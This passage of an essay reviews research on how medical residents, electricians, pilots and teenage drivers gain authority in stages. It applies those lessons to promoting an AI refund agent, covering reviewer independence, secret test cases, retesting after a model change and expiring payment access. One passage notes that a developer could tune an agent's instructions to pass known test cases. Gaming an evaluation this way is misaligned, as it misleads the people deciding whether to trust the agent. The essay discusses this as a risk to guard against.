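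The three figures measure different things. For the entrustment scales, one assessor rated each student on each of two occasions, so the figure shows how steady a student's scores were over time. The other two figures compare two assessors in a case discussion. In addition, the personal-judgement group consisted of earlier students, whose assessors had not yet had the training. The study therefore can't show that the scale improved agreement.

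Dewhirst, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of a novel entrustment-supervision assessment tool*, provide better evidence. They compared a year of emergency medicine assessments before a switch to an entrustment scale with a year of assessments after it, using more than 3,600 forms from each year. Differences between trainees explained 21% of the variation on the old form, which compared trainees with a norm, and 59% on the new one. That is a large improvement, though other things may have changed between the two years. But Ryan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the choice of scale across their seven institutions. A good scale probably helps in some workplaces, but it doesn't remove the need for several assessors.

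### Do the ratings predict anything?

Ratings can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If every assessor gives high marks for confidence, the averages will be stable but will mostly identify confident trainees. So it matters whether the ratings predict outcomes measured independently of the raters.

Some apparent evidence does not meet this condition. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* reports correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between how far teachers would trust 353 medical students with a task and how they rated the students' skill at it. But the same teacher gave both ratings on the same form, so liking a student could easily have raised both.

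*Entrustment and Simulated Performance of Neurocritical Care Advanced Practice Providers* (Harrison, Nobleza and colleagues, 2026) compared entrustment ratings with performance in a simulator. Twenty-eight nurse practitioners and physician assistants from neurological intensive care units each managed two staged emergencies on a manikin, including one in which a patient with a brain injury began to lose their airway. Raters scored the videos against a checklist of 43 actions. Entrustment ratings by supervising doctors had a correlation of 0.57 with these scores. Senior nurse practitioners or physician assistants also rated 17 of the participants, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.02 with the scores.

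Harrison and colleagues think this second group of supervisors may have seen too little of the participants' work, since they worked alongside the participants but rarely managed patients jointly with them. With 17 people, the result could also be due to chance. The 0.57 is questionable too, because the people who scored the videos knew the participants and had also given entrustment ratings. The doctors' ratings followed months of experience (0.85) even more closely than they followed performance, so the doctors may partly have been rewarding experience itself.

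Most studies of patient outcomes use the ACGME's Milestones, so they test entrustment ratings only indirectly. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors with high overall Milestone ratings were no less likely to die or to return to hospital than patients of doctors with low ones. Their estimated death rate within seven days was 2.7% higher, with a margin from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. By contrast, patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on the written certification examination had a seven-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter.

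This result counts against workplace assessment, since a written test outperformed years of observation, but the sample limits how strongly. All these doctors had completed their training, so the data excluded anyone whom a programme had held back for good, and the ratings were tested only on people already judged fit to practise. The examination had the same limitation, however, and still predicted deaths.

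A second explanation is that programmes apply the scale differently. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, examined 4,213 aortic aneurysm repairs by 327 recently trained vascular surgeons, and compared each surgeon's rating with the average for their programme. Among graduates of programmes with a low average (3.5 out of 5), each extra point was associated with half the odds of a major complication. At an average of 4.0, which was about typical for a programme, the association had almost disappeared. Smith and colleagues suggest that the programmes with low averages may have resisted grade inflation and used the whole scale. If so, the ratings do contain information about how future patients will fare, but generous marking removes it.

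Other results are mixed. Smith and colleagues cite one earlier study of Medicare claims that found no link between Milestone ratings and patient outcomes. They also cite work by Birkmeyer and colleagues that linked surgeons' technical skill to their complication rates, which suggests that skill matters but the ratings often fail to capture it. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted what patients reported about their doctors' behaviour a year later. Supervisors may be better at judging how trainees behave towards patients than whether their treatment will work.

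Patient outcomes are an imprecise measure of one doctor's performance. *Developing Resident-Sensitive Quality Measures for Internal Medicine* tried to extract measures of care for each of 793 residents from the electronic records of 132,291 admissions. The rate at which residents appeared to order the recommended antibiotic for pneumonia varied widely with the time window used to match patients to residents.

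### Reviewing an agent's work

The British percentages don't apply to the refund agent. The 31% describes how much trainees differ from one another, and a shop with a single agent has no such differences. The reasoning about error still holds, because clerks differ in strictness and refund requests differ in difficulty, just as assessors and patients do.

Suppose one clerk has approved 500 of the agent's drafts but wrongly believes that the shop refunds sale items for 60 days, when the limit is 30. The clerk will approve every draft that repeats this mistake, so another 500 approvals from the same clerk will not expose it. A second clerk who knows the rule could catch it in an afternoon. But more reviewers help only where their errors differ. If all the clerks learned the rule from the same outdated handbook, the shop needs a reviewer from outside the team, such as the person who wrote the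 current policy.

Several of the shop's clerks can judge the same draft without seeing each other's decisions, because the draft stays on file. This is harder in a hospital, where a procedure such as a lumbar puncture is over once the needle is out. If the clerks disagree about many drafts, the approval rate depends heavily on who was on duty, and it would be unwise to promote the agent based on that rate.

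The cases also need variety. A run of cases without errors limits how high the agent's error rate can plausibly be, but only for requests like those in the run. The shop could therefore sample by type of request and include more of the rare and expensive types than a random sample would.

The shop can also check whether approvals predict outcomes, which medical educators have struggled to do. Its payment records show which refunds the agent prepared and, some weeks later, which ones the shop had to reverse. If the shop reverses refunds that clerks approved without changes as often as those they hesitated over, the clerks' approval is not yet a reason to let the agent pay refunds on its own.

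## How promotion decisions are made and where they go wrong

Suppose a resident has been doing lumbar punctures with a supervisor in the room (level 2), and recent ratings suggest that the supervisor could be elsewhere in the hospital (level 3). The resident stays at level 2 until somebody acts on the ratings. In American residency programmes, a committee reads them and makes a recommendation to the programme director, who decides.

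### From the ratings to the ward

ACGME requires supervisors to observe residents directly and to document an evaluation at the end of each rotation, or every three months if the rotation is longer. Programmes must also use other evaluators, such as patients, fellow residents and other staff. These evaluations go to the clinical competency committee, which has at least three members of the teaching staff and must review every resident's at least twice a year. The committee judges each resident's progress on the Milestones, and in programmes that use EPAs it may also assign a supervision level for each activity.

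The programme director has final responsibility for promotion and may sit on the committee, although ACGME advises programmes to consider how the director's presence could affect the discussion. If the director accepts a recommendation of level 3, the new authority applies from the resident's next lumbar puncture, and the resident has to know its limits and when to call for help.

A supervisor worried about a particular patient can still go back into the room without asking the committee. Taking level 3 away is a bigger step, and presumably the director's decision. Holding a resident back also takes more work than promoting one. The director must draw up a plan for any resident who fails to progress, and a programme that declines to promote someone must follow the hospital's grievance and due process procedures.

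The current rules leave much of the method to each programme. ACGME's proposal for 2028 would require each programme to have a written policy for assessing whether residents are ready to act with "conditional independence" and to supervise their juniors.

### What a committee adds to an average

For *When to trust our learners?* (2018), Duijn, Welink and colleagues asked eight medical teachers in Utrecht what they would need to know before letting a learner do a task such as a lumbar puncture without direct supervision. The teachers gave the most weight to whether the learner knows when the procedure is appropriate, followed by the learner's consistency and what they had seen for themselves. Nine veterinary teachers considered a caesarean section on a cow, and they ranked feedback from people such as animal owners, nurses and peers second. Both groups mentioned the judgement of other supervisors,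 but nobody ranked it. The groups were tiny, but a supervisor deciding alone may well give colleagues' opinions too little weight.

A committee brings those opinions together. According to *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, groups can decide better than individuals when members share information the others lack. For instance, one member may know that the resident's three best ratings all came from unusually easy patients, which the average rating would not show.

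Curtis, Kassam and colleagues (2023), in *Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, observed four meetings of two committees at a Canadian institution and interviewed ten members. Trainees there usually choose which work to have assessed, and one member described trainees who asked for the form only after hearing that they had done a good job. An average of such forms describes a trainee's successes, so some members worried more about trainees with only high scores, who might be avoiding difficult cases. Members also compared scores with written comments, and found that some supervisors had given 3 out of 5 to trainees they described as totally independent. They could also consider things no form covered, such as a trainee's failure to answer emails.

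The same freedom can distort the decision. Curtis and colleagues concluded that the main risks of bias came from who was on the committee, what members thought the committee was for, and their personal experiences with the trainee. A member who remembers one bad night might correct a file that is too favorable, or might give that night more weight than a dozen good ratings. ACGME gives residents access to their evaluations, but a resident can hardly respond to a recollection that nobody wrote down.

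The committees also had little time. They spent about five minutes on a typical trainee and 13 on one they considered weaker, and discussed only five of 28 presentations in depth. Concentrating on the doubtful cases makes sense, but a trainee whose file raises no questions may be promoted without much thought. The person who presents the file therefore has a lot of influence. In one of the two programmes this was the trainee's own adviser, while the other kept advisers separate from the committee.

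Agreement within a committee can also be misleading. *We need to talk* (Hemmer and Kelly, 2017) points out that groups do well when their members judge independently, but that group dynamics can turn "crowds" into "herds". Members could guard against this by each writing down an entrustment level before anyone speaks. Even then, three members who read the same six forms add no new observations of the resident.

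### Why unready trainees move up

In most programmes, training ends on a fixed date. A committee with doubts about a final-year resident has to either approve the graduation or find the time, money and supervisors for an extension. The hospital also needs staff, and has probably already put this resident on next year's rota as a senior, with a new resident due to take the junior place. Curtis and colleagues observed one meeting in which a committee member asked whether a trainee's deficiencies were serious enough to hold the trainee back, and admitted not knowing the criterion. When the standard is that vague, committees are likely to decide based on the end date and staffing needs.

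Supervisors are also reluctant to fail people. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed Australian dermatologists who supervise trainees. Six of the 48 who answered the question (12.5%) admitted that in the past year they had not failed a trainee who should have failed. Eight of 45 (18%) admitted to giving a trainee too high a score. Supervisors who had held back from failing someone reported more discomfort with assessment, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale against 2.4 for the others. The task that supervisors found most uncomfortable was warning a trainee about removal from the programme.

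The survey was small, it dates from 2016, and fewer than half of those eligible replied. But people tend to under-report behaviour like this, and other research supports its findings. Scarff and colleagues cite a survey in which 16.8% of nurses admitted passing a nursing trainee who should have failed, and an experiment in which 17.7% of assessors passed a simulated performance that experts considered clearly unsatisfactory. The assessors in the experiment didn't know the trainee and didn't have to deliver the result in person, so awkwardness can't be the whole explanation. Some may have had low standards or missed the errors.

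Teachers' seniority may also affect their evaluations. *Failure to fail* (Rudland and Rennie, 2022) discusses a study by Swails and colleagues in which junior teachers were less likely than senior ones to give low evaluations. Low evaluations had also become rarer over 15 years, though Rudland and Rennie note that better teaching could have contributed.

Trainees can take advantage of this reluctance. In *The stigma of underperformance in assessment and remediation*, supervisors describe struggling trainees who choose lenient assessors, or "doves", and colleagues who avoid putting criticism in writing. A committee that sees only the forms may then not know there is a problem. Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to performance. *How progress evaluations are used in postgraduate education with longitudinal supervisor-trainee relationships* reports that pharmacy supervisors rarely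 gave the lowest score, but that some deliberately marked first-year trainees down to encourage improvement in the second year.

### Graduating below the desired level

*Minimum Supervision Levels for Graduation and Practice* (2026) shows that the standard a programme states can be far from the one it enforces. In the survey, 54 of 70 directors of American training programmes in paediatric gastroenterology reported what level a trainee must reach to graduate. Level 5 means working without supervision. A trainee at level 4 may still need to discuss a few complex cases, and one at level 3 may need to discuss both simple and complex cases.

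For the five activities specific to the specialty, the usual minimum was level 4. The researchers then asked directors whether they would let a trainee graduate without reaching the minimum, and counted each "yes" as a minimum one level lower. This lowered the median to level 3 for all five activities. For some broader activities, such as research and leadership in the specialty, a few directors would graduate trainees who still needed direct supervision.

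The directors set similar minimums for practicing specialists, so they seem to consider discussing hard cases with a colleague a normal part of the job. That makes level 4 at graduation less alarming than it sounds. The answers date from 2017 and are opinions about hypothetical trainees.

Committees' ratings of real graduates show a similar gap. Schumacher, Michelson and Winn (2025), in *Graduating residents' readiness for unsupervised practice*, collected the levels that committees had assigned to residents finishing general paediatric training. Becker's Hospital Review's *Just 31% of pediatric residents are practice-ready at graduation* reports that, among residents rated on all 17 activities, committees considered 31.3% ready to do every one unsupervised. The share rose from 18% to 38.5% over three years.

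The figure is low partly because it excludes any resident who falls short on even one of the 17 activities. If 89% of residents were ready for each activity, and readiness for one were unrelated to readiness for another, only 0.89 to the power of 17, or about 14%, would be ready for all of them. But 89% was the highest share for any activity, so for each of the 17, at least a tenth of graduates were not fully ready in their own committee's view.

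In surgery the shortfall is larger for some difficult operations. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* (Dann, Picart and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,694 evaluations from the SIMPL app of chief residents, who are in their fifth and final year. The residents were evaluated on foregut surgery (on the gullet and upper stomach) or bariatric surgery (for weight loss). "Meaningful autonomy" means that the senior surgeon only supervised or gave passive help, and "competent" means a rating of at least practice-ready.

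| Operation | Meaningful autonomy | Competent |
|---|---|---|
| Fundoplication, which wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet to stop reflux | 55.3% | 47.4% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Heller myotomy, which cuts a tight muscle at the bottom of the gullet | 26.4% | 17.4% |
| Sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Gastric bypass | 35.1% | 27.1% |
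| All foregut operations | 38.2% | 32.4% |
| All bariatric operations | 50.7% | 40.7% |

For every operation, surgeons gave residents autonomy more often than they judged them competent. This is a reasonable way to train residents while a senior surgeon is in the operating room, but after graduation they keep the autonomy and may no longer have a senior surgeon with them.

The percentages are shares of evaluations, so they don't mean that only a third of residents were competent. The typical resident had just two evaluations, spread over the final year, although competence ratings did not differ detectably between the first and second halves of that year. Use of the app is voluntary, and people may choose to rate unusually good or bad cases. The American Board of Surgery also doesn't include these operations among its core activities for general surgeons, and many hospitals require surgeons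 to train further before doing bariatric work.

The residency programme accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation in the ratings. Some programmes may train residents better for these operations, or their surgeons may rate more generously. Dann and colleagues cannot separate these two explanations, and a hospital that hires a graduate cannot easily do so either.

### Differences between groups of residents

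If supervisors' judgements are partly subjective, committees may promote some groups of residents more readily than others. Kakara Anderson, West and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States*, looked for such differences in 15 paediatric programmes over three academic years. Twice a year they collected Milestone ratings and the levels that committees had assigned for five activities. They also asked residents to report their sex and ethnic group, and 475 of 803 answered. They then compared how long the groups took to reach each level and how their ratings grew over time.

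Most comparisons showed no clear difference between groups, and no group took detectably longer to reach supervision levels 3 or 4 or any of the Milestone levels. Results at supervision level 5 differed for Asian residents, but the estimates for Asian residents overall and for Asian women had opposite signs, so they do not show a consistent delay.

The estimated growth curves differed between groups of residents for two activities, both rated from 1 to 8. For leading a team, Asian men started residency higher than white men (3.2 compared with 1.6) but finished lower (7.1 compared with 8.5). For handing patients over to colleagues, women from groups underrepresented in medicine (mainly Black, Hispanic and Native American residents) finished at 6.5, compared with 7.7 for white men. On the Milestones, residents from underrepresented groups had lower ratings for communication, and Asian residents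 had lower ratings for working within the health system.

These findings are fragile. The sample included at most 28 Asian men, and an estimate of 8.5 on a scale that stops at 8 suggests that the statistical model fits poorly near the top. The analysis of growth in the five activities includes 50 comparisons with white men. Four are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Kakara Anderson and colleagues did not correct for the number of models they ran, and they call the results for combinations of sex and ethnicity exploratory.

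They nevertheless state that the differences reflect unfair assessment, not performance. They base this on earlier research, since their own data contain no independent measure of how well the residents worked. A direct test of bias would need one, for example assessors' ratings of identical recorded performances by different residents.

Assessment may still be unfair despite the many null results. Paediatric residents have reported considerable inequity in their day-to-day assessments, and committees may have corrected biased ratings before assigning levels. Comparing supervisors' original ratings with the committees' final levels would show whether committees reduce group differences or add to them.

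### Training without a fixed end

Competency-based training implies that residents should finish when they are ready. *Competency-based advancement in medical education* (O'Connor, Hobday and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-year trial of this at four American universities. Committees met every three to six months to decide whether each learner could move from medical school to a paediatric residency, and later from residency to practice or further specialist training. Of 56 learners, 44 completed the programme as designed.

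They needed 14.5 to 26 four-week blocks, or about 13 months to two years, to get ready for residency. Residency itself took 29 to 37 months, with an average of 35, close to the usual three years. Flexibility therefore made much more difference in medical school. O’Connor and colleagues found no significant difference in Milestone ratings between these learners and other graduates of the same universities, and 93% of the learners passed the paediatric board's examination at the first attempt. With 44 people, the margin on that figure runs from 81% to 98%. The trial shows that committees can make promotion decisions without relying on the calendar, but it doesn't show whether the resulting doctors are better or worse.

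Getting permission to vary the length of training has been difficult. *Promotion in Place* (2024) describes a scheme in which residents can graduate early or late. Early graduates work as fully qualified doctors at the same hospital until their original graduation date, a period called "sheltered independence". Of 46 programmes in one hospital system, ten were interested, but seven of those withdrew for reasons that included the pandemic, changes of director and uncertainty about how residents would react. The other three asked their specialty boards for an exemption from the required training time. One received it and began the scheme.

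Variable-length training also changes the incentives. The AMA's *“Promotion in Place” could be the biggest change to GME in years* describes a planned version for surgeons in which early graduates would have billing privileges. A hospital could then earn more by declaring a resident ready sooner, so there would still be pressure to promote even without a fixed graduation date.

*Competence By Design* describes Canada's compromise, a national "time-hybrid" system that recommends rotations but makes completion depend on competence. Curtis and colleagues found that committee members were still unsure what to do with a trainee who finished everything in half the time, and one tentatively suggested that such a trainee might not be able to graduate sooner.

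### The same pressures on a company

The project that introduces an AI agent usually has a launch date, which can affect the promotion decision much like a graduation date does in residency. Suppose the shop has announced that refunds will be instant from 1 December, but by late November the agent has handled few expensive refunds and no forged receipts. Like a committee with doubts in the last month of residency, the manager would have to explain a delay more than a promotion. The shop could make delay easier by deciding in advance what evidence it needs and what it will offer customers if the evidence isn't there, such as instant refunds only below £20.

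Review costs can put pressure on promotion decisions, as a hospital's staffing needs can. If a clerk takes three minutes to check a draft and the agent writes 200 a day, checking takes ten paid hours a day. Promotion saves that money immediately, while the cost of wrong refunds comes later and perhaps out of another department's budget. Clerks under pressure to keep up may also approve drafts without reading them properly, which makes the agent's record look better just as the shop is considering promotion.

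Clerks should find it easier to reject an agent's draft than to fail a colleague, since the agent has no career to damage and will not be upset. They may find it harder to contradict the manager who bought the agent. If that manager also decides which drafts to sample and which corrections count as errors, the approval rate can rise without any change in the agent's work. The same conflict of interest arises when a developer's own doctors grade its system, as in Utah's staged test of AI prescription renewals. A shop could give the grading to someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on the launch, and let that person withdraw the agent's payment tool without the manager's consent.

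## Sign-offs in the trades, flying and driving

People from a resident's own training programme usually decide whether the resident can work with less supervision. Electricians, pilots and drivers also gain authority in steps, but government rules set more of the conditions. The rules may require time served, a named person's signature, or a test given by someone other than the teacher.

| Step | Time served | Signature | Separate test |
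|---|---|---|---|
| An apprentice in Washington State becomes an electrician | 8,000 hours of work | The contractor attests to the hours | State examination |
| A US student pilot flies alone | No minimum | The instructor endorses the student's logbook | None |
| A US student pilot becomes a private pilot | 40 hours of flying | The instructor certifies that the student is ready | Oral and flight test with an examiner |
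| A 16-year-old in Ohio gets a driving licence | Six months with a learner's permit and 50 hours of practice | A driving school confirms the required lessons | State road test |

### An electrician's 8,000 hours

The apprenticeship standards of the Construction Industry Training Council of Washington (2024) require apprentice electricians to work at least 8,000 hours, or about four years full-time. At least 4,000 of those hours must be on commercial or industrial wiring, so an apprentice can't qualify by wiring houses alone. Pay rises with every 1,000 hours, from 40% of a qualified electrician's wage to 85%. To move up, an apprentice must also attend classes regularly, keep an average grade of 70%, submit monthly work reports and get satisfactory reports from the employer and the electricians on site.

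Within the first 1,000 hours, the council's apprenticeship committee must review each apprentice and either end the probation or cancel the apprenticeship. An apprentice can't continue past this point just because nobody objected, as a resident with an unremarkable file might.

Washington State's *RCW 19.28.161* requires a qualified electrician to be on the same site as an apprentice for at least 75% of each working day and makes the electrician responsible for the apprentice's work. Each electrician can normally supervise only one apprentice, but may supervise up to four trade-school students. In specialties such as residential wiring, an electrician with three or four learners must stay on site all day and may not do any installation work.

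The same law requires the contractor to attest to the hours. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries rejects hours that a trainee worked under an electrician with an expired certificate, or on a site with too many trainees per electrician, so the log is partly a record of supervision. It still shows little about how well the trainee worked, a weakness it shares with counts of lumbar punctures.

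After 7,000 hours, an apprentice may work without direct supervision if the state issues a special certificate. The certificate lasts six months, cannot be renewed, and does not allow its holder to supervise other apprentices. It comes before the state examination, so it depends on hours worked and on reports from people who know the apprentice. Apprentices must apply for the examination within 30 days of completing their hours and classes. Those who fail must study further and pass within 180 days of completing those hours and classes.

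Authority can also differ by type of work. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *WSR 26-09-070* (2026) allows some apprentices who already hold a specialty certificate to work under that certificate while remaining apprentices in the general trade. The employer must file quarterly reports attesting to the apprentices' hours.

### From a first solo to an airline

In the US, a student pilot's first solo flight depends on one instructor's judgement. Under the federal regulation *§ 61.87 Solo requirements for student pilots* (eCFR), the instructor must test the student on the rules, the airport and the aircraft, and go through every wrong answer. For a single-engine aeroplane, the student must also have trained in 15 areas, including stalls, emergencies and approaches with a simulated engine failure. If the instructor judges the student proficient and safe, they endorse the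 student's logbook. The rule sets no minimum number of hours or landings.

The endorsement covers one make and model of aircraft, and it lapses unless an instructor renews it every 90 days. To fly alone at night, a student needs a separate endorsement, which requires night training at the airport the student will use. eCFR's *§ 61.93 Solo cross-country flight requirements* adds conditions for longer trips.

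eCFR's *§ 61.89 General limitations* bars student pilots from carrying passengers or flying for pay or for a business, so if an instructor misjudges a student, the student is the person most at risk. A hospital can't shift the risk to the trainee in this way, because even a resident's first unsupervised lumbar puncture involves a patient.

In most cases, a pilot needs at least a private pilot certificate to carry passengers. Under eCFR's *Part 61*, which covers pilot certification, the instructor certifies that the student is ready, and a government inspector or authorised examiner then tests the student on the ground and in the air. The result doesn't reflect on the examiner's own teaching. But applicants often choose and pay a private examiner, so a lenient one could attract more business, much as struggling residents seek out lenient assessors.

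The private certificate does not expire, but pilots must stay in practice to use it. They need a review with an instructor every two years, and can carry passengers only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. A licensed pilot's endorsement to fly an unfamiliar kind of aircraft solo has no time limit, unlike a student's, according to a legal interpretation by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. Pilots of two small Robinson helicopters, the R-22 and R-44, must meet separate requirements for training, experience, endorsements and reviews.

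Airlines follow a further set of federal rules, Part 121. A new first officer needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying and more tests. After training on the airline's jet, the new pilot flies for about 25 hours under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced pilot the FAA has approved to assess others. These are usually ordinary passenger flights, so this stage resembles level 2 of the medical scale.

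Airline captains must pass a proficiency check at least once a year under the standard rules, and a check pilot also observes them on a regular route each year. Check pilots usually work for the airline, so they are less independent than outside examiners. Pilots who have not made three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft in the past 90 days must requalify before flying passengers in it again.

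### Graduated driving licences

Graduated driver licensing has three stages. Learners drive only with a supervisor. Newly licensed drivers may then drive alone, but usually with limits on night driving, young passengers or both. The limits end after a set period or at a set age, when the driver gets a full licence.

American states began to introduce graduated driver licensing in 1996. Northern Ireland's scheme took effect on 1 October 2026. According to 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026), learner car drivers there must spend at least six months learning and complete a logbook before the test. After passing, they face passenger limits and must display a special plate for two years.

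Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published a central study of the American schemes in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2011 (abstract reproduced in State of Connecticut, 2011). They analysed fatal crashes in every state from 1986 to 2007, comparing periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when states restricted neither.

| Driver's age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people of that age per year | Estimated difference under a strong scheme | Margin |
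|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

Across all four ages, the estimated benefit is small and could be zero, although a study of 16-year-olds alone would have reported a clear success. *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (Masten, 2011), a dissertation using the same data, is more favourable. It attributes a net reduction of 544 drivers in fatal crashes over 12 years, or about 45 a year nationwide, to special licensing systems for teenagers.

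Masten thinks the most likely reason for the increase at 18 is that some teenagers wait until then to get a licence, because most states' rules no longer apply to them. In California, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 after the scheme began, and more did at 18 and 19. Masten lacked the reliable licensing data needed to check this elsewhere. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* cites a study by Fell and colleagues that also found an increase at 18, so the increase is probably not a fluke of one analysis.

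Some newer licensing schemes give learners less reason to wait until they are older. Northern Ireland's applies to learners of any age, according to 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman’s Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026), although its night-time passenger limit covers only new drivers under 24. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) explains that Australian requirements typically cover all applicants under 25.

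### Better drivers or less driving?

The 2011 rates count everyone of a given age, including people who don't drive. A scheme that kept half of all 16-year-olds from getting a licence would lower the rate at 16 without making anyone a better driver.

A conference paper, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, estimates the two effects separately. Setting the minimum age for driving alone at 16 and a half or later reduced the number of licences by 34.9% and deaths by 14.0%. Deaths fell much less than licences, so these figures do not suggest that the teenagers who still got licences drove more safely. The effects were negligible beyond age 17.

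Masten found no required number of supervised practice hours associated with fewer fatal crashes at any age, and the conference paper found 6.9% more deaths where states required practice hours. But a requirement may do little to change how much people practise, since states largely rely on parents to enforce it, so these results may not show whether practice itself makes learners safer. *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (Klauer, Hua and colleagues, 2025) followed learners in a state that requires 45 hours. Only about half exceeded the minimum, and about 10% of the practice was at night.

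A licensing office can enforce a minimum learner's permit period much more easily, because it can refuse to issue the licence earlier. Masten linked periods of 5 to 6 months and 9 to 12 months to fewer fatal crashes at ages 16 and 17. This link does not establish why there were fewer crashes, because a longer learner stage also delays solo driving, reduces the number of drivers and keeps a supervisor in the car.

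The best evidence here that preparation improves driving comes from Ohio. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) covers 136,643 first-time applicants there. Applicants under 18 needed 24 hours of theory, eight hours with a professional instructor, 50 hours of practice and six months with a permit, while those aged 18 or over needed none of these.

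Drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year, compared with 180 for those licensed at 18. These rates count only licensed drivers, so a fall in the number of licences can't explain the gap. After Walshe and colleagues adjusted for neighbourhood income, education and licensing history, the rate was still 19% lower at 16 than at 18. The 16-year-olds were also less likely to fail their first road test (21.6%, compared with 37.5% of 18-year-olds).

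However, the study had no data on mileage, and the younger drivers still faced restrictions after passing. Drivers who got their licences between the ages of 21 and 24 were also exempt from the training but had only 131 crashes per 1,000, so something besides training must affect the comparison, perhaps maturity or differences between people who start driving at different ages.

The evidence that graduated licensing works by reducing exposure is stronger than the evidence that it builds skill. Reducing exposure can still be worthwhile, because a restricted driver keeps learning. A report from the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, argues that expertise develops only through independent driving on real roads, so the restricted stage can make the most dangerous part of that experience safer. A frozen agent doesn't learn from experience. If the shop limits its agent to refunds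 under £20, the limit reduces possible losses and produces evidence about the agent, but paying a thousand small refunds won't make the agent any better at handling its first £200 refund.

The increase at 18 also suggests a risk for companies. If the shop requires staged approval for new agents but not for upgrades to existing software, a department in a hurry could add the payment tool to its old chatbot. Applying the requirement to every way to get payment access would remove that temptation.

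### Applying the sign-offs to an agent

Washington's limit on apprentices per electrician would need a different unit for AI, because one agent can produce more drafts than several clerks can check. The shop should limit the number of drafts per clerk instead. A clerk who spends three minutes on each draft can check about 140 in a seven-hour day. The shop could also apply the idea that badly supervised hours don't count, by excluding from the agent's record any approval a clerk gave too quickly to have read the draft.

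A flight instructor's signature is credible because the instructor trained the student and could lose their own certificate for signing a false record. Responsibility is more spread out in medicine, where a programme director often relies on other people's ratings. The shop could follow the flying model by naming one person to sign for the agent's authority to pay refunds, and requiring that person to have read a good sample of its work. But an instructor has seen many students and knows how they tend to go wrong. An agent may fail in ways that no clerk would, so the signer's experience with people would help less. The shop would also have to hold the signer to account itself, since an outside regulator usually wouldn't.

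A separate examiner should be easier to arrange for an agent than for a resident. Someone who did not write the agent's instructions could test it on difficult refund requests in a copy of the shop's system where no money moves. The agent would act unsupervised, as a student pilot does on a solo flight, without putting customers at risk. The examiner should keep the requests secret, because a developer who knows them can adjust the instructions until the agent handles those particular cases.

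The examiner should also record every failed attempt. In Ohio, each road test a driver failed before passing was associated with an 8% higher crash rate in the first year. That percentage doesn't apply to software, but an agent that passes on its sixth set of instructions gives the shop less reason for confidence than one that passes on its first, especially if the test cases were the same each time.

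Tying authority to specific equipment also makes sense for an agent. Suppose a shop instructs its agent to enter refunds in pence, then switches to a payment system that takes amounts in pounds. A refund of £20, entered as 2000, would become £2,000. The agent's earlier record doesn't show that it can use the new system, so the shop should take away its authority to pay until someone has tested the two together. A change of model is more like a change of pilot than a change of aircraft, and it calls for retesting too.

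The case for expiry dates is less direct. Pilots' and surgeons' skills fade without practice, which is also why an EPA can expire. A frozen agent's abilities don't fade while it is idle, but the shop's products and policies change, and so do dishonest customers' tricks, so an old test result gradually becomes less relevant. An expiry date also ends access by default if everyone is too busy to review it. A student pilot's endorsement works this way, ending unless an instructor acts, whereas software permissions often remain until someone removes them. The shop could end the agent's access to payments after 90 days unless the named signer reviews recent cases and renews it, though this won't help if the signer renews it without looking.

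Expiry dates can also stop a temporary stage from becoming permanent. In Ireland, learner drivers who have not passed the test within seven years must now start the whole process again (Cunningham, 2026, *Laws around learner drivers will get tighter this weekend*). An agent could likewise spend years on the "act after approval" rung while clerks approve its work out of habit. A time limit on that rung would force the shop to promote the agent, improve it or stop using it.

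## Limited authority for new employees and newly appointed doctors

Most jobs have no equivalent of an electrician's state examination or a pilot's flight test. An employer taking on a clerk or a loan officer usually relies instead on probation, which makes it easier to dismiss the newcomer during the first few months, and on a delegated limit, which caps what an employee may do alone, such as approving refunds of up to £50.

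Probation and limits on authority work independently, though they are easy to confuse because newcomers often face both. A clerk on probation may be allowed to approve refunds of any size, while a clerk who has worked at the shop for ten years and would be hard to dismiss may still need a manager's approval for refunds above £500. Probation makes a hiring mistake easier to correct once the employer notices it, and a limit on authority reduces the damage the mistake can do before then.

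### Limits that rise with experience

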